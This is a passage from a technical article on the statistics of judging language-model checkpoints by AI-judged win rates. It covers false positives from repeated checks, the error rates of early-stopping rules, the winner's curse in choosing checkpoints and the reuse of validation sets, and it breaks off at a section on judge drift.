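The formula also assumes that the judge recognises wins and losses equally accurately, so a true win rate of 50% is still measured as 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers but only 70% of incorrect ones. If a pairwise judge recognised wins and losses at those rates, a checkpoint exactly as good as the reference would get a measured win rate of 60%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found errors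 of this kind in practice. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the raw win rate for Claude 4 Opus was higher than the rate from human labels, and for some other models the usual intervals around the raw rate never contained the rate from human labels.

The judge's accuracy may also differ between the models being compared. When Fiedler used Gemma 4 31B to mark answers to biology questions, $J$ was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. If a judge were 70% accurate on one checkpoint and 80% accurate on the next, and both had a human win rate of 60%, their AI-judged win rates would be 54% and 56%. The apparent improvement would arise only because the second checkpoint's answers were easier to judge.

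## What happens when the win rate is checked many times

A developer who evaluates each of 20 checkpoints on 253 prompts gets 20 win rates, all with a standard error of about three points. Training stops at the first win rate that meets the stopping rule's condition. Statisticians call this optional stopping, which means deciding when to stop collecting data, or in this case when to stop training, based on the results so far.

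Suppose the policy is exactly as good as the reference, so the judge's long-run win rate is 50%. A two-sided 5% test finds a difference if the measured win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which on 253 prompts means below 43.8% or above 56.2%. Chance alone produces such a result, a false positive, 5% of the time. If the developer keeps testing until a win rate falls outside those limits, every test is another chance of a false positive, so the overall false positive rate is higher than 5%.

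### Repeated tests on accumulating data

Medical statisticians have calculated how much repeated checks raise the chance of a false positive. A clinical trial recruits patients over years, and its organisers usually want to analyse the results along the way. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results before the end. Of the 38 trials whose organisers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

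In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied the chance of a significant result within the first 50 tests and how soon the error rate becomes noticeably high. The rate rises early. In Pocock's table, a two-sided 5% test repeated at equal intervals gives a false positive 8% of the time after two looks, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. The rate is 37% after 100 looks, and Patra and Jha (2026) got 37.6% when they simulated a study of that kind in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate reaches 100% with unlimited data. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives 19% for five interim analyses, but Pocock's table gives that figure for ten.

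The error rate rises slowly after the first few looks because each analysis includes all the earlier data. With equal batches of patients, the test statistics at looks $j$ and $k$ (with $j<k$) have a correlation of $\sqrt{j/k}$. This correlation is 0.71 between looks 1 and 2 and 0.95 between looks 9 and 10, so the tenth look adds little to the error rate.

Clinical trial researchers were slow to act on this. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, report that stricter thresholds for interim analyses came into general use in the late 1990s. Uncorrected testing is still common in software monitoring. *Who Drifted* (2026) found that it raised false alarms there on up to 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

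### Why a training run is different

A trial gathers more and more evidence about the same two treatments, but each check during a training run evaluates a new model. The verdicts on checkpoint 3 are not evidence about checkpoint 4 in the same sense, and checkpoint 4's win rate doesn't include them. The trial figures apply directly only when a developer keeps adding prompts to the evaluation of a single checkpoint until the result is significant.

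If every look uses fresh prompts, the readings are independent, and the chance of at least one false positive in $k$ looks is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k,$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate of one test. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and 20 looks this is 64%, the figure that the statistics note *Multiple significance tests* gives for 20 comparisons with no real differences. This is far above the 25% for accumulating data.

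Most developers reuse one set of prompts, as Yuan and colleagues did when they monitored training, so the readings are correlated. If the correlation were perfect, all 20 tests would give the same result and the error rate would stay at 5%. With a partial correlation, the rate is between 5% and 64%. The table shows the chance of at least one false positive if the readings are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$.

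| Looks | Accumulating data (%) | Fresh prompts (%) | Reused prompts, $\rho = 0.5$ (%) | Reused prompts, $\rho = 0.8$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 14 | 23 | 18 | 13 |
| 10 | 19 | 40 | 29 | 17 |
| 20 | 25 | 64 | 42 | 22 |

The correlation is probably nearer the lower value. In Miller's example it was one third for two identical checkpoints, and at that correlation the chance of at least one false positive in 20 checks is 52%. Stopping only on high readings halves the false positive rate at each check, but with fresh prompts the chance over 20 checks is still 40%.

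Reusing prompts concentrates false positives in fewer runs. The average number stays at one in 20 looks at the 5% level, whatever the correlation. Among runs with at least one false positive, the average is 1.6 with fresh prompts and 4.5 with reused prompts and a correlation of 0.8. If the reused prompts happen to suit the policy better than typical prompts do, they inflate the win rate at every checkpoint, and the developer sees one significant win after another. The developer can mistake these wins for confirmation when they all come from the same unlucky draw of prompts.

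Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2025) showed this with simulated medical studies in *Data Gluttony*. They compared seven useless treatments with controls, using either a separate control group for each treatment or the same 100 control patients for all seven. At least one false positive occurred in 23% of simulations with a shared control group and 31% with separate groups, but three or more occurred in 2.9% with a shared group and 0.4% with separate ones. In another simulation, they tested the same patients for a difference in survival at one year and again at five years. When the first test gave a false positive, the second did too 85% of the time. This is an extreme case, because the two test statistics were more closely correlated (0.97) than checkpoint readings are likely to be.

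The same problem weakens rules that require several significant results. *Steady Continuous Monitoring is (Just Barely) Impossible for Tests of Unbounded Length* (2024) considers a test that needs significant results in three of six looks. If each look has an error rate of $\delta$, the whole test's error rate can be as high as $6\delta/3 = 2\delta$, or 10% when $\delta$ is 5%. If the looks were independent, it would be about 0.2% for the same $\delta$. A team that reuses its prompts gets an error rate between the two.

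### Thresholds without a test

Many stopping rules involve no significance test, but they still have error rates. Suppose a run stops the first time its measured win rate against the starting model is 55% or more. If training has had no effect, a win rate measured on 253 prompts will be that high about 5% of the time. With 20 checks, each on new prompts, the chance that the run stops by mistake rises to 65%.

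A 60% threshold reduces this error to under 2% of runs, but it protects less well against overstating a real gain. If the policy has levelled off at a long-run win rate of 57%, each reading has an 18% chance of reaching 60%, and there is a 98% chance that at least one of 20 readings on fresh prompts will do so. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the model had met the target, although it does beat its starting point.

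Requiring two passes in a row reduces this problem. *RL-ADA* (2026), a method that trains customer-service agents against simulated adversaries, runs three to eight matches and stops when the agent's win rate against frozen opponents is at least 60% in two consecutive matches and differs by no more than 5 points between them. Each match averages two runs of 180 conversations. If all 360 conversations were independent, an agent with a constant true win rate of 57% would reach 60% at least once in eight matches about two thirds of the time, but twice in a row only about one time in ten. The actual chance of two in a row is likely to be higher, because the conversations come from only ten scenarios and the opponents don't change.

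The limit on change is less useful. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so an agent whose true win rate had risen by 5 points since the last match would still count as stable about half the time.

### Consecutive declines in a flat run

A rule that stops after several declines in a row seems cautious, because one bad reading can't trigger it. Its error rate is easy to calculate for a run whose quality is flat. Assume that the noise is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the readings is equally likely, and that no two readings are exactly equal. Three readings can come in $3! = 6$ orders, and only one of them has two declines. Four readings can come in $4! = 24$ orders, and only one has three declines. So

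$$P(r_1 > r_2 > r_3) = \tfrac16, \qquad P(r_1 > r_2 > r_3 > r_4) = \tfrac1{24}.$$

A run of 20 readings contains 18 windows of three and 17 windows of four, so the expected number of times the win rate falls twice in a row is $18/6 = 3$, and the expected number of times it falls three times in a row is $17/24$, or about 0.7. The chance of at least one such run is harder to calculate because the windows overlap. Treating them as independent gives $1-(5/6)^{18}$, or 96%, for two declines in a row and $1-(23/24)^{17}$, or 52%, for three.

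Exact counts confirm that these figures are close. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) counts orderings that never rise twice in a row, and the same counts apply to declines because reversing an ordering turns its rises into declines. OEIS's *Number of permutations of n elements not containing the consecutive pattern 123* shows that only 3.4% of the orderings of 20 numbers avoid a double rise, so 96.6% of flat runs contain a double decline. OEIS's *Number of permutations avoiding the consecutive pattern 1234* gives 52.6% for orderings without a triple rise, so 47.4% of flat runs contain a triple decline. The four-reading case can be checked by hand. Each of the two three-reading windows has a 4/24 chance of a double decline, and both have one in 1/24 of cases, so the chance of at least one is 7/24. This matches the OEIS count, in which 17 of the 24 orderings have none.

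A patience counter, which counts all readings since the last new best, stops a flat run even sooner. The reading at look $t$ is the highest so far with probability $1/t$, so new bests quickly become rare. The table gives the chance that each rule has stopped a flat run by a given look.

| Readings | Two declines in a row (%) | Three declines in a row (%) | Patience of two (%) | Patience of three (%) |
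|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52 | 11 | 89 | 62 |
| 8 | 67 | 17 | 98 | 85 |
| 10 | 77 | 23 | >99 | 95 |
| 20 | 97 | 47 | >99 | >99 |

As with a single decline, using more prompts doesn't help: the declines in a flat run get smaller but are just as frequent. (Exact ties make them slightly less frequent. On 253 fresh prompts, neighbouring readings tie about 4% of the time.)

Noise shared by all the readings doesn't affect how often a flat run shows a decline either. Each reading is $r_t = w + S + e_t$, where $S$ is the random error from the choice of prompts and $e_t$ is the random error from that checkpoint's answers and verdicts. Whether $r_{t+1}$ is below $r_t$ depends only on $e_{t+1}$ and $e_t$, because $w$ and $S$ cancel. Reusing prompts therefore doesn't make these declines rarer, although it does lower the false-positive rate of a test against 50%.

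Stopping a run that will stay flat does no harm to the model, but a slowly improving run looks much the same. Suppose the long-run win rate rises by half a point at every look, for a total gain of 9.5 points over 20 looks. With 253 fresh prompts each time, the chance of a double decline in any given window is about 13%, compared with 17% for a flat run, and the rule still ends the run early about nine times in ten. Reusing prompts helps here because it makes the rise easier to see against the noise, but with a correlation of 0.5 the rule still stops almost as many of these runs.

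Real checkpoints also differ slightly from one another, even when a run has no overall trend. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured how much benchmark scores fluctuate over the last checkpoints of a run. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations also gave more varied scores when the researchers changed the random starting weights or the order of the training data. If the differences between checkpoints built up, so that each checkpoint's quality was the previous one's plus a random step, the next reading could be equally likely to rise or fall regardless of earlier readings. Three declines in a row would then occur in 77% of 20-reading runs instead of 47%.

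### Continuing only after a win

The rule that trains on only while each checkpoint beats the previous one can stop at a single bad reading. Suppose a checkpoint truly beats its predecessor 53% of the time. With 253 prompts, 50% is 0.96 standard errors below the expected reading. The chance of a reading below 50% is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.50-0.53}{0.0314}\right) = \Phi(-0.96) \approx 0.17,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About one time in six, the developer stops a run that has just improved.

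The risk of a false stop accumulates over a run. If each step has a true win rate of 53% over the previous policy and the comparisons are independent, more than half of runs end by the fourth comparison, and only 16% continue past the tenth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that completed ten such steps would beat the starting model 77% of the time. Using about 750 prompts lowers the chance of a false stop to 5% per step, but 40% of runs would still end within ten comparisons.

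The rule is better at ending runs that have stopped improving. When neighbouring checkpoints are equally good, it has a one-half chance of stopping training at each check, so it allows one unnecessary stretch of training on average. When the newer checkpoint is worse, with a true win rate of 47%, the rule lets training continue about one time in six.

### Different mistakes and their costs

A developer who stops training too soon misses further improvement, while one who stops too late mostly wastes compute, as long as they have saved the good checkpoint and can still identify it. A developer can also falsely declare an improvement, whether or not the run ended at the right time.

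Guarding against false claims of improvement can make stopping too early more common. A developer worried about false claims might continue training only if a checkpoint beat the previous one by a statistically significant margin. On 253 prompts, this requires a measured win rate above 56.2%, which a checkpoint with a true win rate of 53% would reach only 16% of the time. The developer would rarely mistake noise for progress, but would stop most slowly improving runs at the first check. It is better to continue training on weak evidence and require strong evidence before claiming that the final model is better.

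Real declines can be large, which also favours waiting. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a comparison of human and AI-generated training data at three budgets, the helpfulness win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the largest budget. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run evaluated every five steps on 81 prompts, with answers scored against written criteria. The average score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. This fall would be more than two standard errors even with the noisiest possible scores, where every answer gets either 0 or 1. A developer who waits for a fall of that size before stopping will use more compute but end fewer good runs by accident.

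Running fewer judged evaluations also limits false alarms. *Human or Synthetic?* proposes deciding when one is needed by tracking the share of answers that break off before the end of their last sentence. In the Olmo run, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as the win rate fell. Whenever a win rate changed by more than one point between budgets, the share moved in the opposite direction. Calculating the share doesn't require a judge, so a developer can do it for every checkpoint and run a full evaluation after a sharp rise. The paper recommends it only as a check, not as a stopping rule, because a policy can get worse even when its answers still end in complete sentences.

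### EvalStop

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the consecutive-declines rule as a way to save compute on a shared cluster. Their system ends a training job after its evaluation score falls $k$ times in a row, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to other jobs. The default for RLHF runs is $k = 2$.

The stopping rule was tested in a simulator, with 200 jobs per experiment. In the main experiment, 80% of the jobs were RLHF runs. In about 60% of those runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the other RLHF runs, the underlying score kept rising to the end. The simulator added random noise to the scores and gave the stopping rule no labels to distinguish the runs.

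The rule caught 99.3% of the over-optimised runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were over-optimised. It cut the compute spent after the peak by 22% relative to the same scheduler without early stopping. A rule based on training loss caught only 38.3% of the over-optimised runs, because in the simulator the loss levelled off at about the same time whether or not a run was over-optimised.

Zhang and colleagues report that EvalStop wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy RLHF runs, but the actual rate seems slightly higher. One of their baselines stops every RLHF run at a fixed point, so its false-stop rate among healthy runs should be 100%, yet they report 64.5%. That figure would make sense if they also counted the other fine-tuning jobs, which that baseline never stops, in the denominator. Counting only healthy RLHF runs, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%.

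Either figure is far below the 52% chance of a double decline in six readings from a flat run, although the simulated RLHF runs had only about six readings each. The difference comes from the shape of the simulated curves. The healthy runs always improve, and with so few evaluations the score usually rises by more than the noise between one and the next. More noise makes the rule less reliable:

| Standard deviation of the noise (points) | Stopped runs that were over-optimised (%) | Over-optimised runs stopped (%) | Reported false-stop rate (%) |
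|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 85.3 | 77.4 | 11.6 |
| 12 | 81.1 | 69.6 | 14.0 |

The 3-point row corresponds roughly to a win rate measured on 253 prompts, and the 5-point row to one measured on 100.

The choice of $k$ matters too. With $k = 1$ the rule stopped 127 jobs. Only about 92 runs were over-optimised, so at least 35 of the stops were mistakes. With $k = 3$ it stopped 57 jobs, and with $k = 4$ it stopped only two, because few runs had four readings left after their peak.

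Zhang and colleagues also found that evaluating every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, compared with 10% when evaluating every 15%. They conclude that frequent evaluation can save more compute than it uses. But they do not report false stops by evaluation frequency, and false stops should be most common when evaluations are frequent. Evaluating every 5% gives about 20 readings per run, with smaller real gains between them. If a healthy run levels off for its last eight readings, the probability of a double decline among those eight alone is 67%. Some of the compute saved may therefore have come from ending good runs.

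The simulation shows how the rule behaves on curves its designers chose, but it can't show how often real runs follow those curves. A real run may level off and then improve again, or dip after a change in the training data, and EvalStop would treat either as a possible peak. The simulated noise is also independent between checkpoints, and Zhang and colleagues expect noise that persists across checkpoints to cause more false stops. They say the main remaining test is to replay the rule on logs of real RLHF and DPO runs. The simulator models the evaluation score as the model's true quality plus random noise, so its results don't show how the rule would perform with a judge whose errors grow during training.

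## What happens when the highest-scoring checkpoint is kept

A developer can avoid stopping too early by training to the planned end, measuring every saved checkpoint and keeping the one with the highest win rate. But a checkpoint can score highest because it is good, because of chance, or both, so its measured win rate is on average higher than its true one. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases, where the company that most overestimated a field's value tended to win.

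### How far the highest reading overstates

Suppose $K$ checkpoints all have the same long-run win rate $w$. Each reading has standard error $\sigma$, and every pair of readings has correlation $\rho$. As before, write each reading as $r_k = w + S + e_k$, where the shared error $S$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and the checkpoint's own error $e_k$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The shared error moves every reading by the same amount, so it has no effect on which one is highest, and it averages zero. Only the largest of the separate errors matters:

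$$E\left[\max_k r_k\right] = w + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_K,$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal variables. The table gives the overstatement for readings with a standard error of 2 points, which takes 625 prompts.

| Checkpoints | $m_K$ | Overstatement, independent readings (points) | Overstatement, $\rho = 0.5$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
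| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 5.8 | 4.1 |

If 20 checkpoints are all exactly as good as the starting model, their true win rate is 50%, but the highest-scoring one will show about 53.7% on fresh prompts, or 52.6% on reused prompts with a correlation of 0.5. With 253 prompts, these figures rise to 55.9% and 54.2%.

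An ordinary error bar around the highest reading doesn't account for how that reading was selected. A 95% interval contains the true rate only if none of the 20 readings is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. If the readings are independent, the chance of that is $0.975^{20}$, or about 60%.

The InfoMem runs described earlier kept the best of about 60 checkpoints, each scored on 128 examples, so the standard error of a score could be as large as 4.4 points. With that standard error, if the checkpoints had been equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best validation score would have been about 7 points too high. This error needn't affect published results that come from separate benchmarks, but it makes the validation score a poor guide to how good the model is.

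### A wrong number and a wrong choice

Real checkpoints differ, so part of a high reading is deserved. Suppose the long-run win rates are themselves spread normally around an average, with standard deviation $\tau$, and let $s = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ be the size of each checkpoint's own error. The readings then have a spread of $\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$ around their common average, and the highest is expected to exceed that average by $m_K\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$. A share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of this is real, and the rest is luck:

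$$\text{real gain} = \frac{m_K\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \frac{m_K\,s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}.$$

The best checkpoint is expected to be $m_K\tau$ above average, so the quality lost by sometimes choosing another one is $m_K\tau$ minus the real gain. For 20 checkpoints, 2-point standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the results in percentage points are:

| True spread $\tau$ | Highest reading above the average | Real gain over an average checkpoint | Overstatement | Loss compared with the best checkpoint |
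|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Keeping the highest-scoring checkpoint can be worthwhile even when the reported gain is badly inflated. If the true spread among checkpoints is 1 point, two thirds of the chosen checkpoint's apparent advantage is luck, but that checkpoint is still 1.1 points better than average.

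The loss from choosing wrongly is also limited, because wrong choices are rare when the checkpoints are far apart and make little difference when they are nearly equal. Under these assumptions, the loss peaks at $0.3\,m_K s$, or 0.8 points here, when $\tau$ is about $0.79s$. These results all concern the judge's long-run win rate. If the judge ranks the checkpoints in the wrong order, selection can make the model worse by human standards.

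*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the two errors differ with a small example. Two models have true success rates of 50% and 50.5%, and each attempts 500 tasks. The worse model gets the higher score in 43.4% of draws. On average, the winning score is 1.25 points too high, but the winner's true success rate is only about 0.2 points below the better model's. When the true rates are 10 points apart, the average overstatement falls to 0.008 points, because the better model almost always wins.

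### Estimating the overstatement from the readings

The same reasoning gives a rough correction. In the invented run at the start, the eight readings against the starting model averaged 59.25%, and checkpoint 7 had the highest, 63%. Suppose the readings came from 253 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints' results. The variance of the eight readings is 8.5 (in squared points), and chance alone would produce about 4.8, so a little over 40% of the variance reflects real differences between checkpoints. Keeping that share of checkpoint 7's 3.75-point lead over the average gives an estimate of about 61%.

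That estimate depends heavily on the first checkpoint, which was saved when training had barely begun. Without it, the other seven readings average 60% and have a variance of 4.7, no more than chance would produce. Those seven readings give no evidence that checkpoint 7 is better than its neighbours, and the best estimate of its win rate is 60%. Including early checkpoints makes the true differences between checkpoints look large, so the correction lowers the late checkpoints' win rates too little.

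Xu and colleagues propose a correction that needs no assumption about how quality is distributed. They draw a random sample of tasks with replacement, using fewer tasks than the original set, and find which model scores highest. They record how far that model's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set, average this over thousands of samples, and scale the result down to allow for the smaller sample size. The samples have to be smaller because resampling at full size preserves chance gaps between near-equal models as if they were real, so the winner changes too rarely. A developer who has kept every verdict for every checkpoint can do this without generating or judging anything new.

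In a simulation modelled on the 173 entries in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Their method left an error of 0.21 points. Shrinkage towards a common average left an error of 1.10 points, probably because most of the 173 models scored far below the leaders and had the same effect as the early checkpoint above. Their method can overcorrect when one model is well ahead. In the example with a 10-point gap, it subtracted 0.18 points when almost no correction was needed.

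On the real SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, two entries tied at 79.2% on 500 tasks, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues also estimated how much each entry's rank might change with different tasks, and placed 13 entries in a leading group whose order the test could not determine. A developer could likewise report late checkpoints as a group of near-equals from which one was chosen.

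Of the cases studied, AlpacaEval 2 is the closest to checkpoint selection. It uses a language model to judge answers to 805 instructions against those of GPT-4 Turbo. Correcting for the inflation that comes from picking the highest score lowered the best of 208 win rates only from 77.83% to 77.29%. Checkpoints from one run can score much closer together than the top models on a public leaderboard, so this drop is a poor guide to how inflated the best checkpoint's win rate will be.

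Using more prompts reduces the overstatement only as fast as it reduces the standard error. For 20 equally good checkpoints with win rates near 50%, getting the overstatement below one percentage point takes about 8,700 prompts if the measured win rates are independent, and about 4,400 if their correlation is 0.5.

### Whether selection beats keeping the last checkpoint

Comparing the highest-scoring checkpoint with an average one is a weak test, since nobody picks a checkpoint at random. People who don't select by score usually keep the last checkpoint. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, published in September 2026, is the most careful test of whether selecting by score does better than keeping the last one.

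The study began with 75 completed runs in 24 configurations, using models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics or common-sense questions. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 saved checkpoints. In the median run, the most accurate checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the least accurate, so it seemed that choosing the right checkpoint could improve accuracy substantially.

To see how much of this was luck, the researchers randomly split the test questions in half 200 times for each run. Each time, they chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34), so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

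The main experiment used validation questions to choose a checkpoint and separate test questions to score it. The number of validation questions varied from 32 upwards. The table gives the results, in percentage points with 95% intervals, for choosing the checkpoint by the accuracy of its generated answers.

| Runs | Validation questions, at most | Gain from using all of them instead of 32 | Gain over the final checkpoint, using all |
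|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in mathematics | 305–313 | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| 12 in common sense | 1,024 | 0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| 12 in school mathematics | 1,024 | 0.40 (0.06 to 0.66) | 0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |

More validation data clearly led to better choices. But in the 60 mathematics runs, choosing with 32 questions gave a model 0.31 points worse than the final checkpoint on average, and adding questions only made the chosen model about as good as the final one. Similarly, choosing by accuracy beat choosing by validation loss by 0.71 points in those runs, but only because choosing by loss gave models 0.70 points worse than the final checkpoint.

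The researchers rightly call the gain over the final checkpoint unresolved, because an interval that includes zero doesn't show that the gain is zero. For the mathematics runs, the interval does make an average gain of more than about a third of a point unlikely. Selection was ahead in nine individual configurations and behind in ten. The common-sense result deserves extra weight because the researchers trained those 12 runs specifically for this test and fixed the analysis before training began.

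The study bears only indirectly on judged preference training, because it covers supervised fine-tuning and scores answers by whether they match a known correct one. It has no judge whose verdicts could vary or mislead. The final checkpoint was probably also harder to beat than it often is in preference training, because these runs lowered the learning rate steadily to the end and the results show no sign of a steep late decline. When a preference-training run peaks early and then gets much worse, as many of the DPO summarization runs did, choosing an earlier checkpoint could gain several points. The need to choose a checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure the gain on another should still apply.

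There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained three models of up to a billion parameters on school mathematics, with three seeds each, and saved ten checkpoints per run. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward on a validation set did better than keeping the last one in six of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and worse in the other six. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds.

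Xu, Li and Salas (2026), in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, examined how stable the choice of checkpoint is when a language model judges a model that answers questions about images. They repeatedly drew 500 to 800 examples from a pool of about 2,400 and ranked the checkpoints on each draw. On the original data, which included many images with text too blurred to read, 32.5% of pairwise orderings reversed between draws. After they removed those images, 11.2% did. Their measure of how consistently the same checkpoint came first also depended on the judging method. It was 0.38 when the judge scored answers separately, 0.82 when it ranked several together and 0.89 when it compared pairs. The last figure somewhat overstates the advantage of pairwise comparison, which came last and involved only the leading candidates. A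 judge with a fixed bias would also pick the same checkpoint consistently, whether or not it was the best.

### Comparisons outside the run

The $K$ in the formula is the number of readings that could have been chosen, which is often far larger than the number of checkpoints in the reported run. A team that tries five learning rates with three seeds each and saves 20 checkpoints per run has 300 candidates. If all the candidates were equally good and their readings were independent with 2-point standard errors, the highest reading would be 5.8 points too high on average, compared with 3.7 for a single run. Abandoned runs count too, because the team would have kept any that had scored well.

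A different judge prompt can change a checkpoint's win rate but can't improve the model, whereas a different seed or learning rate may. If a team tries two wordings of the judge's instructions on three benchmarks, each checkpoint has six possible win rates, and 300 checkpoints have 1,800. Reporting the benchmark or wording with the largest gain further overstates the improvement, even after the team has settled on a checkpoint.

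The overstatement grows slowly at these sizes, rising by little more than half with fifteen times as many candidates. The greater danger is that a developer comparing methods will give one more attempts than another. Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, but the developer takes the best of 20 readings for the new one and the best of four for the old. If the readings have independent 2-point errors, the new method will seem 1.7 points better on average. Giving both methods the same number of attempts removes this advantage, though both scores remain too high.

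### Repeated use of one validation set

The formula also assumes that the candidate checkpoints don't depend on the readings. This is true of a single planned run, because measuring the checkpoints doesn't change them, and a rule that ends the run early only leaves some of them untrained. The assumption fails when a team uses the results of one run to change the learning rate, the data or the reward for the next. The later models then depend on the validation prompts, and may suit those prompts better than new ones. A self-improvement loop can create the same dependence within a single run.

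Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list tuning training settings and checking a stopping condition among the common ways people reuse a validation set adaptively. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much this reuse can inflate a score. In their attack, a competitor submits random lists of yes-or-no answers to a hidden test, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority answer for each item. The kept lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With as many random lists as test items, the combined list should score about 71%, although it does no better than chance on new items.

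Ordinary tuning overfits far more slowly than this attack, which works because the competitor controls the answer to each item separately, while a change of learning rate affects all prompts at once. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 entries by 200 teams in a real Kaggle competition to predict photo quality. The entrants received their public scores throughout, yet those scores differed little from scores on hidden data.

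Two methods from 2015 are meant to make reuse safe. Dwork and colleagues' "reusable holdout" keeps a guarded set of data that the analyst can query only through an algorithm, Thresholdout. Applied to win rates, it would work like this:

1. The developer measures a checkpoint's win rate on ordinary selection prompts.
2. The algorithm measures it on the guarded prompts and compares the two rates, adding random noise to the comparison.
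3. If they are close, it returns the rate from the selection prompts, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they are far apart, it returns the guarded rate plus more noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it answers no more questions.

The noise makes each answer depend very little on any single guarded prompt. Whatever the developer trains next therefore can't fit those prompts closely.

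The Ladder, a simpler method, reports a new score only if that score beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. A developer who sees only clear improvements can't adjust the next run to small chance changes in the score.

Neither guarantee is useful for a validation set of typical size. The table gives the number of prompts needed to keep errors within 5 points over 20 checkpoints, with 95% confidence.

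| Method | Prompts |
|---|---|
| One shared set, with checkpoints that don't depend on the readings | 1,300 |
| A fresh set for each checkpoint, with later ones free to depend on earlier readings | 27,000 in total |
| The Ladder, for the best score only | 240,000 |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of one | 4.5 million |

The first two figures follow from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average, and the others follow from the theorems in the two papers. All are worst-case figures, and actual errors should usually be much smaller. Still, they show that a team with 20 checkpoints would do better to collect new prompts than to run Thresholdout, which is designed for analysts who run enormous numbers of queries on very large datasets. With 1,000 prompts and 20 checkpoints, the Ladder's theorem guarantees only that the best score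 is within about 30 points of its true value.

The Ladder has a practical version that suits a team tuning many runs. It requires a new model to beat the best so far by one standard error of the paired difference, rather than by a fixed margin. With 253 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 3 points. Blum and Hardt tested this version against their attack on 4,000 test items. The ordinary leaderboard became badly wrong as the number of entries grew, while the Ladder's best score was off by no more than the highest of the same number of random scores would be. The Ladder therefore prevents the extra error from adapting to earlier readings, but leaves the winner's curse in place. Blum and Hardt prove that no scoring rule can do much better, since some error of that kind remains even when all the entries are fixed in advance.

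To use the Ladder, a team would hide individual win rates from the people who design the runs, and announce a result only when a checkpoint clearly beats the project's best. All runs in the project need to share one record of the best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses competitors who hold several accounts, and finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Starting a new record for every run would have the same effect as opening a new account.

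## When the judge changes during training

The calculations so far assume that the judge stays the same, but a training run can last for weeks and the judge may change in that time. Judge drift is a change in how the judge scores the same answers. It can shift every later win rate in one direction, and using more prompts does not reduce that shift.

### How a judge can change

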